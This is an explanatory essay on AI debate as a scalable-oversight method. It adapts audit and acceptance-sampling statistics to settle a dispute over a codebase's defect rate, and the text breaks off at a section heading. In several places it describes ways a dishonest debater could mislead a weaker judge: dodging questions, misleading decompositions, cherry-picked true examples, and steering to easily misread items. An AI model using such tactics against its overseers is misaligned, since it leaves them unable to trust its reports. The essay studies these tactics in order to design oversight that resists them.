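# Using audit sampling to settle disputed defect rates in AI debate

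## Why one example cannot settle a claim about a proportion

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems of roughly equal ability argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic rules. Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks as the winner the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to look for weak points in the other's case. The method rests on the paper's central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper treats whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

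Irving and colleagues first illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments, leaving out beaches, temperatures and air fares, and stops at a statement the judge can assess. This works only because a debater wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. They note that human judges may find this rule unintuitive, in which case explicit instruction will matter.

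Real debaters needed structured rules to narrow a dispute in this way. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trials that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019, in which humans debated tricky physics problems. In free-form debates, the dishonest side kept dodging requests to discuss one part of its argument, so the team moved to structured rounds. The debaters pick one contested claim, and the next round concerns only that claim. The judge decides the whole debate on the last, very narrow round. The rules treat an argument as correct if the other side cannot show a flaw in it.

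Whether debate helps weaker judges in practice depends on the judge and the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate worked better on all nine of its tasks than consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, and gave mixed results otherwise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of disputed claims about COVID also did better with debate than with consultancy. Results for AI judges are still mixed. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just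 short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In experiments like these, the judge typically chooses between two answers, but a dispute about how much of a large work is bad concerns a proportion.

### Three claims about a codebase

In this example, two debaters disagree about how many of a codebase's 10,000 functions are defective. A function is a named piece of a program that does one job, and here it counts as defective if some permitted input makes it do the wrong thing. The proponent defends the codebase and says that at most 2% of the functions (200) are defective. The challenger says that 6% (600) are. (In the research papers, Alice often plays the proponent and Bob the challenger.) The codebase is the artifact under dispute, and a claim about the share of its functions that are defective is an aggregate claim. The judge can examine only a few functions.

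Suppose the parties disagree about whether the codebase has any defects. The challenger points to one function and supplies an input on which it fails, and the judge runs the function on that input. The failure proves that the codebase has a defect, whatever the other 9,999 functions look like. Debate works best in cases like this, because the challenger does the searching and the judge makes only one check.

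There is fairly direct evidence that such checks help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model propose solutions to programming and logic problems and a critic agree or disagree with each one. A weaker model, acting as judge, then passed or failed the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, which judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points less often. On the programming problems, the critic could give the judge an input on which the program failed. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic there was hardly better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge tended to accept its objections without checking them, so even the easy case needs a judge who runs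 the counterexample.

One failing function does not refute the proponent's actual claim, because the proponent has already conceded that there may be 200 such functions.

| Claim | The judge confirms one defective function | The judge confirms one sound function | What refutes the claim outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a defect | Proves it | Leaves it open | 10,000 sound functions |
| There is no defect | Refutes it | Leaves it open | 1 defective function |
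| At most 2% are defective | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | 201 defective functions |

In principle the challenger could prove the proponent wrong by presenting 201 defects. Proving the proponent right by the same method would take 9,800 sound functions. Barnes and colleagues aimed for debates that a judge could read and decide in ten minutes. At that pace, the judge would need more than 33 hours for 201 contested functions and over 1,600 hours for 9,800.

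### Thirty true examples on each side

Suppose a challenger brings 30 defective functions and the judge confirms them all. This doesn't settle whether the codebase has 200 defects or 600, because a codebase with either number could contain those 30. The proponent can accept the whole list and still maintain her 2% claim. She can also answer with 30 sound functions, and the challenger can accept all of those too, because his own figure of 600 defects leaves 9,400 sound functions.

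Evidence should move a judge from one hypothesis toward another only to the extent that it is more likely under the second. A capable challenger who has searched the codebase can show 30 defects whether the rate is 2% or 6%. The probability of seeing them is close to 1 either way, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1, and a judge who reasons correctly keeps the same opinion as before. The same is true of the proponent's 30 sound functions.

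The judge doesn't know the denominator, which is the number of functions the challenger read to find the 30 defects. If he had read them in random order, that number would help the judge estimate the defect rate, because he would have needed to read about 500 functions at a rate of 6% and about 1,500 at a rate of 2%. But the exhibit doesn't include it, and the challenger had every reason to search where defects are common, such as in an old module that nobody maintains.

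When a lottery rather than a debater picks 30 functions, all 30 will be sound about 55% of the time if 2% of functions are defective, and about 16% of the time if 6% are. Finding all 30 sound is therefore roughly three and a half times as likely if the proponent is right, which is modest but real evidence in her favour. They could be the same 30 functions she would have chosen to display, but the result is evidence because they were picked at random.

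An early debate experiment seems at first to contradict this, because its judge did much better with evidence chosen by opponents than with evidence chosen at random. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge was correct 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them, and the honest debater's choices more than made up for the misleading ones.

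A single pixel can settle a dispute between two digits. If the dispute is between a 4 and a 9, some places on the image are bright in one and dark in the other, and the honest debater can reveal one of them. The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and the researchers suspect this was because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing darkness where an 8 would be bright, but the rules didn't allow it. In a dispute over whether a defect rate is 2% or 6%, both debaters always lack decisive evidence of this kind, because any single function, defective or sound, is possible at either rate.

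Barnes and her colleagues encountered the same problem in verbal arguments. Their dishonest debaters often broke a question down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but, within that framework, led to the wrong answer. A rule that punishes false statements does little against a debater who makes none. The challenger in the codebase can correctly object that the proponent's display is unrepresentative, but she can say the same of his.

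### Settling an exact count by halving

Irving and colleagues describe a method in the original paper that lets one function decide the matter after all. Their example is a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some enormous limit. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the counts for the two halves must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the part with a false count, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

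With 10,000 functions, the same game takes at most 14 halvings. The proponent says that there are 200 defects, 120 in the first 5,000 functions and 80 in the rest. The challenger disputes one of the two figures, the proponent splits that figure in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single function, which the judge tests. Only addition connects the steps, and Irving and colleagues single out simple operations like addition as the case where debate can easily combine many pieces of evidence. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea, showing that with all-powerful debaters a judge could decide very complex questions about a million-bit input by reading only around 20 bits.

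Checking the single function settles the count only because the debaters already have all the other counts. The proponent needs a correct figure for every block of code the challenger might pick, which in practice means knowing the state of all 10,000 functions. Irving and his colleagues describe the same requirement for averages over a large data set, where the debaters must compute the statistic for smaller and smaller subsets and the judge needs some way of understanding which subset they mean.

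The proponent can also lose over a small counting error, a rule that suits prime numbers better than software. Suppose she states a total of 180 and the truth is 183. Her claim of "at most 2%" is correct by a comfortable margin, yet the challenger can trace the discrepancy to a function she miscounted, and she loses. Because the challenger steers the game toward its last function, a dishonest one will try to end on whichever function the judge is most likely to misread.

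Requiring complete knowledge can hurt the challenger just as badly. He may have good reason to think the rate is near 6%, from the way the code was written or from failures in use, without knowing where most of the defects are. Barnes and her colleagues describe the general problem, in which a debater knows that a large argument contains a flaw but cannot locate it, and so loses under rules that presume an argument correct until someone shows the flaw. This presumption would be odd for a disputed rate, because the rate does not depend on where any particular defect is.

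### What an auditor does instead

Financial auditors face this problem routinely. They have to form an opinion on thousands of transactions without reading them all, and the company under audit has an interest in which ones they read. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in order to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. The auditor selects items so that every item could be chosen, examines those, and projects the result onto the population. In the standard's example, an auditor examines 50 items out of 1,000, finds $3,000 in overstatements, and projects $60,000 for the whole. The projection can be wrong, because a sample may contain proportionately more or fewer errors than the population does. The PCAOB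 accepts some of this uncertainty when the cost of examining everything outweighs the harm a mistaken conclusion would do.

In the codebase dispute, someone would draw functions at random from the full list, instead of the judge asking either debater for examples. The debaters would argue about each drawn function, and the judge would rule on each and then compare the share of defects with the two claims. Neither debater would need to know where the defects are.

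It is less clear whether a debate judge can use the same method, because the auditor's task is easier in several respects. An auditor generally understands an invoice about as well as the people who issued it. The judge in a debate is assumed to be weaker than both parties, and may be unable to tell a sound function from a defective one without their help. Both parties gain from influencing what counts as a function, which functions are on the list and how the judge reads the ones sampled. The judge may also be able to examine too few functions to distinguish a defect rate of 2% from 6%, let alone from 3%. Debate theorists have begun to use random checks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which the second debater can pick a sub-claim at random and have a fair chance of finding a false one, provided that the conclusion does not depend on just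 a few sub-claims.

The parties may also dispute what share of a novel's scenes are badly written, or what share of a long plan's steps would fail. Neither a novel nor a plan divides into separate parts as cleanly as a codebase does. Two competent readers can disagree about a scene that both have read carefully, and a scene can be good on its own and still contradict another one 200 pages earlier. In a plan, one failed step out of 500 may be trivial or may make all the later steps useless, so a low failure rate is not reassuring until someone has said which steps matter.

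## How auditors set up a test of a population

An auditor who checks a few items is sampling only if she means to project the result onto the whole population. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, gives the example of an auditor who tests the recorded value of several items in stock. She must follow the rules for sampling if she means to project the result onto the whole inventory, but not if she only wants to find errors in those items. By this definition, the challenger who presented 30 defective functions was searching for defects rather than sampling.

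An auditor makes most sampling decisions before she looks at any item. The table shows these decisions for a common audit test, which checks whether staff approved a company's payments, and for the dispute over 10,000 functions.

| Step | Audit of payment approvals | Dispute over the codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Learn whether staff approve payments as company rules require | Learn whether few enough functions are defective to accept the codebase |
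| Population | All payments in the year | All 10,000 functions |
| Unit | One payment | One function |
| Frame | The payments ledger | A list of functions taken from the source files |
| Deviation | A payment with no record of approval | A function that does the wrong thing on a permitted input |
| Tolerable rate | 5%, for example | 5%, if the buyer would accept that many defects |
| Expected rate | Usually zero | 2%, by the proponent's own account |
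| Allowable risk | Often 5% to 10% | Whatever risk of a wrong verdict the buyer can bear |
| Selection | Random numbers | A lottery over the list |
| Examination | Look for the approval of each payment drawn | Hear both parties on each function drawn, then rule |
| Projection | Take the sample's rate as the best estimate for the year | Take the sample's rate as the best estimate for the codebase |
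| Conclusion | Rely on the approvals, or do more testing | Accept the codebase, or decline to |

### Deciding what to count

The PCAOB distinguishes two kinds of test. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether a company's safeguards, such as approvals, work as intended, and usually expresses the result as a rate of failures. In a substantive test of details, the auditor checks whether the recorded figures are right, and the result is an amount of money. A payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, so the rate of wrong figures is ordinarily lower than the rate of control failures.

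The same gap exists in software. Requiring a second programmer to review every function is a control. If 6% of functions never had a review, the share of defective ones may be much smaller, and a challenger who reports the 6% truthfully could still mislead a judge who takes it for a defect rate. The codebase dispute concerns the work itself, as a substantive test does, but its answer is a rate, as in a test of controls. The closest match in auditing is probably attribute testing, in which the auditor checks whether items have some property, such as whether sampled transactions had the correct percentage of sales tax added. *Thematic Review Audit sampling* (2023), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, describes this kind of testing.

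The defect rate depends on which functions the population includes. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 functions are single lines that return a stored value, and none of them is defective. If 600 of the other functions are defective, the defect rate is 6% when the population includes the single-line functions and 8.6% when it leaves them out. Either choice could be reasonable, but the parties have to make it before anyone draws a sample.

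It can also be unclear what counts as one unit. When a company needs two controls together to prevent an error, the PCAOB has auditors treat the pair as a single procedure. Similarly, two functions that together check an input might count as one unit. Counting functions also gives a one-line function the same importance as a 900-line one, but auditors can correct for this by weighting items.

Next, someone has to define what counts as a deviation. The AICPA guide covers this step between the objective and the population. In the codebase, whether a function is defective depends on which inputs are permitted, and the documentation may not make clear whether empty lists are. If 400 functions crash on empty lists but are otherwise sound, the proponent's count of 200 defects and the challenger's count of 600 could both be correct under different definitions. Sampling could not resolve that disagreement,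 because the parties would already agree on how every function behaves and dispute only what "defective" means.

### Items missing from the list

A sample can only contain items on the list it is drawn from. In the PCAOB's example of unpaid bills, a company has left some debts out of its accounts, so an auditor could check every recorded debt and find nothing wrong. To find the missing debts, she has to sample from a source that would include them. For example, she can sample payments the company made after the year ended and check whether the accounts showed a debt for each purchase made before then. To find sales the company never recorded, she can start from shipping documents.

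Auditors call this the completeness of the population, and they often test it separately. They may check that a company report is complete before they use it as a frame. In one of the FRC's illustrations, an auditor needs 40 items to reach a conclusion about a balance but only 15 to test the completeness of the report behind it. The regulator found that audit teams often confused the two purposes, and some tested the amounts on only the smaller number of items needed for completeness.

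Completeness can fail in two ways in a codebase. Some functions may exist but be missing from the list, perhaps because a tool generates them when the program is built. The judge could look for these by recording which functions run during use, drawing a sample, and checking that each one is on the list. Other functions may be missing because nobody wrote them. If the specification requires the program to reject expired passwords and no function does so, the program can let users in with expired passwords even though all 10,000 existing functions are sound. To find such gaps, the judge would have to draw a sample of the specification's requirements and ask the proponent to show the function that meets each one.

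Plans have the same weakness. Suppose every step in a plan for moving a laboratory would work, but no step covers the freezer. Sampling the steps cannot reveal this omission, but sampling the laboratory's equipment inventory can, if the judge looks for the step that moves each item drawn. The result is a share of equipment, not of steps, so it can't simply be added to the defect rate and needs its own tolerable rate.

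To test whether a stock record is complete, an auditor picks goods from the warehouse floor and looks for them on the record. She has no independent list of what is on the floor, so she can't easily select items at random, and the FRC gives this as a case where a less formal selection may still be the best available. A debate judge faces the same difficulty when a specification leaves out an obvious need.

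### Setting the tolerable rate and the risks

The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate the auditor could accept without changing her plans. It depends on how much she intends to rely on the result. In the PCAOB's examples, an auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control, and will not test it any other way, might set the rate at 5% or less. If she plans to rely on it less, or has other evidence that it works, a rate of 10% or more may be reasonable. For a substantive test, she instead sets a tolerable misstatement, which is an amount of money.

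In the codebase dispute, 2% and 6% are the parties' estimates of the actual defect rate, not tolerable rates. If the buyer would accept up to 5%, the proponent's figure is three percentage points below the limit and the challenger's is one point above it. If the buyer would accept 8%, the codebase passes on either figure and there is no need to sample.

The expected rate is the auditor's advance guess at the deviation rate she will find. The nearer it is to the tolerable rate, the more items she has to test. Auditors often plan on finding no deviations, but a judge could hardly do that here, since the proponent has conceded up to 200 defects.

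A sample can mislead in either direction, and the PCAOB has separate names for the errors in each kind of test:

| | The sample looks better than the population | The sample looks worse than the population |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive test | Risk of incorrect acceptance: she concludes that a balance has no material misstatement when it has one | Risk of incorrect rejection: she concludes that a balance has a material misstatement when it has none |
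| Test of controls | Risk of assessing control risk too low: she trusts the control more than she should | Risk of assessing control risk too high: she trusts the control less than she could |

Auditors worry mostly about accepting accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. When a sample looks worse than the population, the auditor does more work and ordinarily arrives at the right answer. But a debate usually ends with the verdict, so an honest proponent who loses because of an unlucky sample gets no further investigation. A judge therefore has to limit both the risk of accepting a false claim and the risk of rejecting a true one from the start.

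How much risk to allow depends on the other evidence. The PCAOB sets out a simple model:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

TD is the allowable risk of incorrect acceptance for the sample. AR is the overall risk the auditor will accept of missing a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount. IR is the risk that the account would contain such a misstatement if there were no controls, CR is the risk that the company's controls would miss it, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other checks would miss it. If AR is 5%, IR is at its maximum of 1, CR is 50% and AP is 30%, the allowable risk for the sample is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. If the auditor has no controls or other checks to rely on, it falls to 5%.

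A debate judge who knows little about the codebase is close to this last case, and should not copy the looser risk levels that auditors use when they have other evidence. The PCAOB warns auditors against borrowing risk levels from other fields, because an audit combines many related tests. The model also assumes that nonsampling risk, such as the chance that the auditor fails to recognise an error in an item she examines, is negligible. That assumption is much harder to justify when the judge is weaker than both debaters.

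An amendment to paragraph .11, on nonsampling risk, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The Ohio Society of CPAs (2025) lists the changes to the sampling standard among those that accompany QC 1000, a new standard for how audit firms control the quality of their work. The PCAOB (2026) revised QC 1000 in September but kept its effective date, also 15 December 2026.

### Drawing the sample and reading the result

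An auditor can give every item a chance of selection by using random numbers, or by taking every hundredth item from a random starting point. In haphazard selection, she picks items without any system while trying to avoid bias. The PCAOB accepts this method for getting a representative sample in substantive tests, but the FRC considers the risk of bias greater and wants firms to encourage random selection where feasible.

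Statistical sampling selects items at random and uses probability theory to measure the risk of a wrong conclusion. Any other approach is nonstatistical. The PCAOB allows both, but an auditor who uses judgement instead of the mathematics should ordinarily end up with a sample at least as large as an efficient statistical one. The risk comes from leaving most of the population unexamined, so it is the same whether or not the auditor calculates it. For a debate, statistical sampling has a clear advantage because the judge can state the risk in advance, which leaves the parties less to argue about afterwards.

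The auditor applies the same procedure to every item she draws. If she can't examine an item in a test of controls, perhaps because the documents are missing, she should ordinarily count it as a deviation. In a substantive test, she first considers whether treating the item as wrong would change her conclusion, and looks for other evidence if it would. A judge could similarly count a function as a defect if it won't run because the proponent has withheld a file it needs. Doing the same when the file is there but the judge can't follow the code would be harsher.

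To project errors in amounts from a sample to the population, the auditor divides the errors she found by the share of items she examined. In the PCAOB's example, $3,000 of errors in 50 of 1,000 items projects to $60,000. She then adds any errors from items that she examined in full. For rates, the sample's rate is the estimate, so three defects among 60 functions would project to 5%, or 500 of the 10,000 functions.

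Before the auditor compares the projection with the tolerable figure, she still has to allow for the chance that her sample understates the true figure. Suppose she could tolerate $50,000 of misstatement in a balance of $1 million. A projection of $10,000 would give her reasonable assurance that the true amount is tolerable, but one just below $50,000 might not, because the true amount could easily exceed $50,000. For rates, the PCAOB gives the example of a sample of 60 items and a tolerable rate of 5%. If the auditor finds no deviations, she may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low, but if she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high.

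Two defects in a sample of 60 is a rate of 3.3%, below the tolerable 5%. The auditor has shown neither that the population is good enough nor that it is bad. If a judge failed every sample with two or more defects, about a third of samples from a codebase in which exactly 2% of functions are defective would fail. So a failed test does not establish the challenger's claim of 6%, and a judge who awards him the win because of it is placing the burden of proof on the proponent. That may be a sensible rule for software that could do serious harm, but someone has to choose it openly.

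The auditor also considers why each deviation happened. The AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017), a chapter from a later edition of its guide, points out that an error with an unusual cause may be a sign of other errors in the population with unusual causes of their own. This is a good answer to the proponent in a debate, who will be tempted to explain a sampled defect as a freak case that is no evidence about the other functions.

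### What large audit firms do

These rules leave auditors a lot of choice. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) asked sampling experts at the national offices of six international firms, including the Big 4, open-ended questions about their firms' policies. Three firms used statistical methods for tests of controls, and four used them for tests of details. The rest used nonstatistical methods.

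Most of the firms that gave figures for control tests wanted 90% to 95% confidence (a sampling risk of 5% to 10%). They set tolerable rates between 5% and 10% and typically planned for no deviations. Christensen and colleagues used these figures to calculate sample sizes, which ranged from 22 items for a tolerable rate of 10% at 90% confidence to 59 items for a tolerable rate of 5% at 95% confidence. In tests of details, the required confidence ranged from 30% to 96%, depending on the account's risk and the other evidence. Most samples in these tests had between 10 and 100 items.

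The FRC's review of seven UK firms suggests that differences in sample size come mainly from such inputs, not from different methods. When the regulator entered the same high-risk scenario into each firm's calculator, with no assurance from other work, the sample sizes ranged from 71 to 79 items. For frequently operating controls, where the firms' assumptions varied, they ranged from 10 to 60. Two firms let teams plan for one deviation instead of none, which raised the sample size from 25 to 40.

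Firms differ more over how to respond when a sample turns up deviations or errors. Two of the six in the American survey allowed a team that found a deviation to double its sample and rely on the control if no more turned up. Another generally didn't, because it expected to find further deviations. One firm prohibited teams from treating an error as an anomaly and leaving it out of the projection. An expert at another said its teams did this in fewer than half of the cases where they sampled, and didn't need to consult anyone outside the team. In a debate, allowing a second sample only after a bad result would give the proponent another chance to pass, which would raise the risk of incorrect acceptance above the level the judge had planned for.

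The survey covers firms' policies as their own experts described them, and audit teams may behave differently. Evidence on this is mixed. Durney, Elder and Glover, in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, used data from an audit firm and found that auditors took larger samples and evaluated errors better after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened American audit regulation. The FRC looked at sampling in eight inspections and found that teams rarely recorded the reasons for their key judgements. Some teams had overestimated the evidence from other work and examined too few items.

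### An investigator and a judge

An auditor is a single investigator with access to the company's records. She can question staff, observe how they work and revise her plans when the results surprise her. She often knows which accounts are likely to contain errors, and the PCAOB expects her to use that knowledge and reserve sampling for items she has no particular knowledge about. She uses her professional judgement to set the tolerable rate and the allowable risk, and to evaluate the result.

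A debate judge must make the same decisions with much less knowledge, and hears from two parties who each know which answers would help them. The proponent gains from a broad population, a narrow definition of a defect and a high tolerable rate, and the challenger gains from the reverse. The poorly recorded judgements that the FRC criticised would be worse in a debate, because the losing side could fairly suspect that the judge had settled the rules after seeing the result. But the judge can expect help from the challenger, who has every reason to point out a defect in any function drawn. When an auditor overlooks an error in an invoice, there may be nobody else who wants her to find it.

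## How many items must be examined

The number of functions a judge must examine depends mainly on how close the two disputed defect rates are, and also on how much risk of error is acceptable. It hardly depends on the size of the codebase.

### When every sampled function is sound

Suppose a share p of the functions are defective. A function drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n functions drawn at random are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is 0.05 or less, a judge who sees n sound functions and no defects can rule out the rate p, and any higher rate, with 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

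n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Defect rate to rule out | Sound draws needed, with no defects |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first of these figures explains the PCAOB's example, in which 60 items without a deviation support a tolerable rate of 5%. A shortcut, the rule of three, is that n is roughly 3/p for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Equivalently, n sound draws rule out defect rates above about 3/n, so after 100 sound functions the judge can rule out rates above about 3%.

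This test suits a proponent who claims that there are almost no defects, but not one who concedes a rate of up to 2%. A single defect in the sample of 59 is enough to fail a test of the 5% limit. In the AICPA guide's tables, one deviation in 60 items does not rule out rates of up to 7.7%. If exactly 2% of the functions are defective, the sample contains no defects only about 30% of the time, so the proponent would usually fail even though her claim is true.

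### Why the size of the codebase hardly matters

The formula above treats every draw as independent, as if the judge put each function back before drawing the next. In practice nobody examines the same function twice. If D of the N functions are defective, the first draw is sound with probability (N − D)/N, the second with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying n of these fractions gives the hypergeometric probability that the whole sample is sound:

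C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table gives the smallest sample that rules out a 5% defect rate, calculated with this exact formula.

| Functions in the codebase | Sound draws needed to rule out 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 45 |
| 500 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 59 |

The judge needs to examine no more functions from a population of a million than from one of 10,000. Population size matters only because each draw changes the defect rate among the remaining functions, and drawing 59 from 10,000 barely changes it. The AICPA found the same pattern for a sample that allows for a few deviations. With an expected deviation rate of 1% and a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor needs 93 items from a population of either 5,000 or 100,000, and 45 from a population of 50.

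The finite-population correction is worth making when the sample is a large share of the whole. To rule out a defect rate of 0.1% in a codebase of 10,000 functions, the judge needs to draw 2,588 functions, about a quarter of the codebase, and find no defects. Without the correction, the judge would need to draw 2,995.

A judge can test a claim about a defect rate in a huge artifact with the same effort as in a moderately large one. But the same rate means more defects in a larger artifact. If a sample rules out a defect rate of 5% or more, a codebase of a million functions could still have nearly 50,000 defective ones. And if only one function had a critical defect, a sample this small would almost certainly miss it.

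### What a narrow margin costs

To limit the risks of rejecting a good codebase and accepting a bad one, a judge needs a sample large enough to distinguish between two defect rates. Manufacturers and their customers have long handled this problem with acceptance sampling, in which a buyer accepts or rejects a delivered batch, called a lot, based on a random sample. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces its early use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. The military could not test every bullet because testing used them up, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle.

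Grubbs (1949), in *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans*, framed the problem in a way that fits the codebase dispute. The inspector names an acceptable defect rate and a higher, objectionable one. She then looks for the smallest sample, and the largest number of defects to allow in it, such that lots at the acceptable rate will usually pass (95% of the time in Grubbs's plans) and lots at the objectionable rate will usually fail (90% of the time). There is less reason to favour one side in a debate, so the figures below use a 5% risk for each type of error.

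For rates p₁ and p₂, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁)]²

The numerator measures how much the number of defects varies by chance at each rate, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail. The denominator is the gap between the rates. Because the fraction is squared, halving the gap makes the sample roughly three to four times as large in the cases below.

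| Rates to tell apart | Draws from a very large codebase | Draws from 10,000 functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 6% | 240 | 235 |
| 2% and 5% | 385 | 370 |
| 2% and 4% | 765 | 710 |
| 2% and 3% | 2,600 | 2,070 |
| 5% and 6% | 5,600 | 3,600 |

Exact binomial calculations give similar figures. With 238 draws and a limit of eight defects, a codebase with a 2% defect rate fails 5.2% of the time, and one with a 6% rate passes 4.9% of the time. Because defects come in whole numbers, keeping both risks below 5% requires 259 draws and a limit of nine. For rates of 2% and 3%, the exact calculation gives about 2,620 draws.

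If each function took ten minutes, the time Barnes and her colleagues had in mind for a whole debate, examining 235 functions would take about 39 hours and examining 2,070 would take 345. A human judge could feasibly spend 39 hours to settle the original dispute between 2% and 6%, though it would be a long job. If the challenger had claimed 3% instead, the job would take two months of full-time work, and the parties would do well to ask first whether the answer would change what anyone does.

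The last row matters if the buyer's limit is 5%. A sample of 370 is usually enough to confirm that a codebase with the proponent's 2% defect rate is below the limit, but reliably showing that one with the challenger's 6% rate is above it takes nearly ten times as many draws.

Auditors can use smaller samples because they mostly control only one of the two risks. For an expected rate of 2% and a tolerable rate of 5%, the AICPA's table gives a sample of 181 items and allows four deviations. This limits the risk of accepting a population with a 5% deviation rate to one in 20. But a population with a rate of exactly 2% fails the test about 30% of the time.

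### Reading a result of 3 in 100

Suppose a judge can make only 100 draws and finds three defective functions. The best single estimate of the defect rate is 3%, or 300 defective functions in the codebase. This is closer to the proponent's figure than to the challenger's, but it does not settle the dispute.

To see which defect rates remain plausible, the judge can try higher and higher rates and calculate how often each would produce three defects or fewer. A rate of 6% would do so about 14% of the time, and a rate of 7.6% would do so 5% of the time. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore 7.6%, which matches the AICPA's table. Trying lower and lower rates, and calculating how often each would produce three defects or more, gives a lower limit of about 0.8%. These limits are called exact because they come from the binomial distribution itself rather than a normal curve, which fits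 poorly when defects are few.

Both 2% and 6% lie between the limits. A rate of 2% produces exactly three defects in 100 about 18% of the time, and a rate of 6% does so about 9% of the time. The result is about twice as likely if the proponent is right, which is weaker evidence than the 30 sound functions from the lottery in the earlier example. If the buyer will accept at most 5%, the judge cannot yet say that the codebase passes. Doubling the sample might not settle this, because six defects in 200 would still leave an upper limit of 5.9%.

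The 95% means that if judges calculated such an upper limit in many disputes, it would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of them. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this codebase's defect rate is below 7.6%. To claim that, judges would also need a view about which rates were likely before anyone sampled a function.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A judge who has to plan for 240 functions may have the answer well before examining them all. If the first 40 include ten defects, the judge doesn't need to examine the other 200. Double sampling is one plan that allows for stopping early. As SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* describes it, the inspector accepts a lot if the first sample has few defects, rejects it if there are many, and draws a second sample only if the number falls in between.

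The AICPA gives a plan with up to four steps for a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and a 10% risk of relying too much on a control. The auditor examines 50 items and accepts the control if she finds no deviations. Otherwise she continues to totals of 101, 152 and finally 203 items, accepting if she has found at most one, two or three deviations respectively. If she finds four at any stage, she stops and rejects the control. When the true rate is 0.5%, she examines about 65 items on average, compared with 77 under a fixed plan. However, the four-step plan assumes a very low rate, and a codebase in which 2% of functions are defective would pass only about 62% of the time.

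Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on wartime inspection problems, extended this idea to allow a decision after every item. His sequential probability ratio test compares how likely the results so far are under the challenger's claim with how likely they are under the proponent's. The ratio of the two starts at 1 and is updated after each item. In the codebase dispute, a defective function is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%, so each defect multiplies the ratio by 3. A sound function is slightly less likely at 6%, so each one multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. With both risks set at 5%, the judge finds for the challenger if the ratio reaches 19 and for the proponent if it falls to 1/19.

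If no defects turn up, the proponent wins after 71 functions. Each defect offsets about 26 sound functions. Three defects in a row at the start would win the case for the challenger, because each one triples the likelihood ratio and 27 is past the threshold. By Wald's approximation, which is slightly low, the test takes about 140 draws on average if the true rate is 2% and about 100 if it is 6%. This is roughly half the fixed sample, although a single run can take much longer.

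Wald's test sets its two thresholds in advance. The risk of error rises sharply if a party can keep applying an ordinary test and stop when the result is favourable. Suppose the proponent's claim is true, and the challenger asks for a standard 5% test after each of ten equal batches, stopping at the first result in his favour. He has about a 19% chance of a false win. If he can keep adding batches and testing without limit, he will eventually get a false win. For the same reason, the AICPA warns auditors not to use its fixed-sample tables when they sample in steps.

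### Tests that allow stopping at any time

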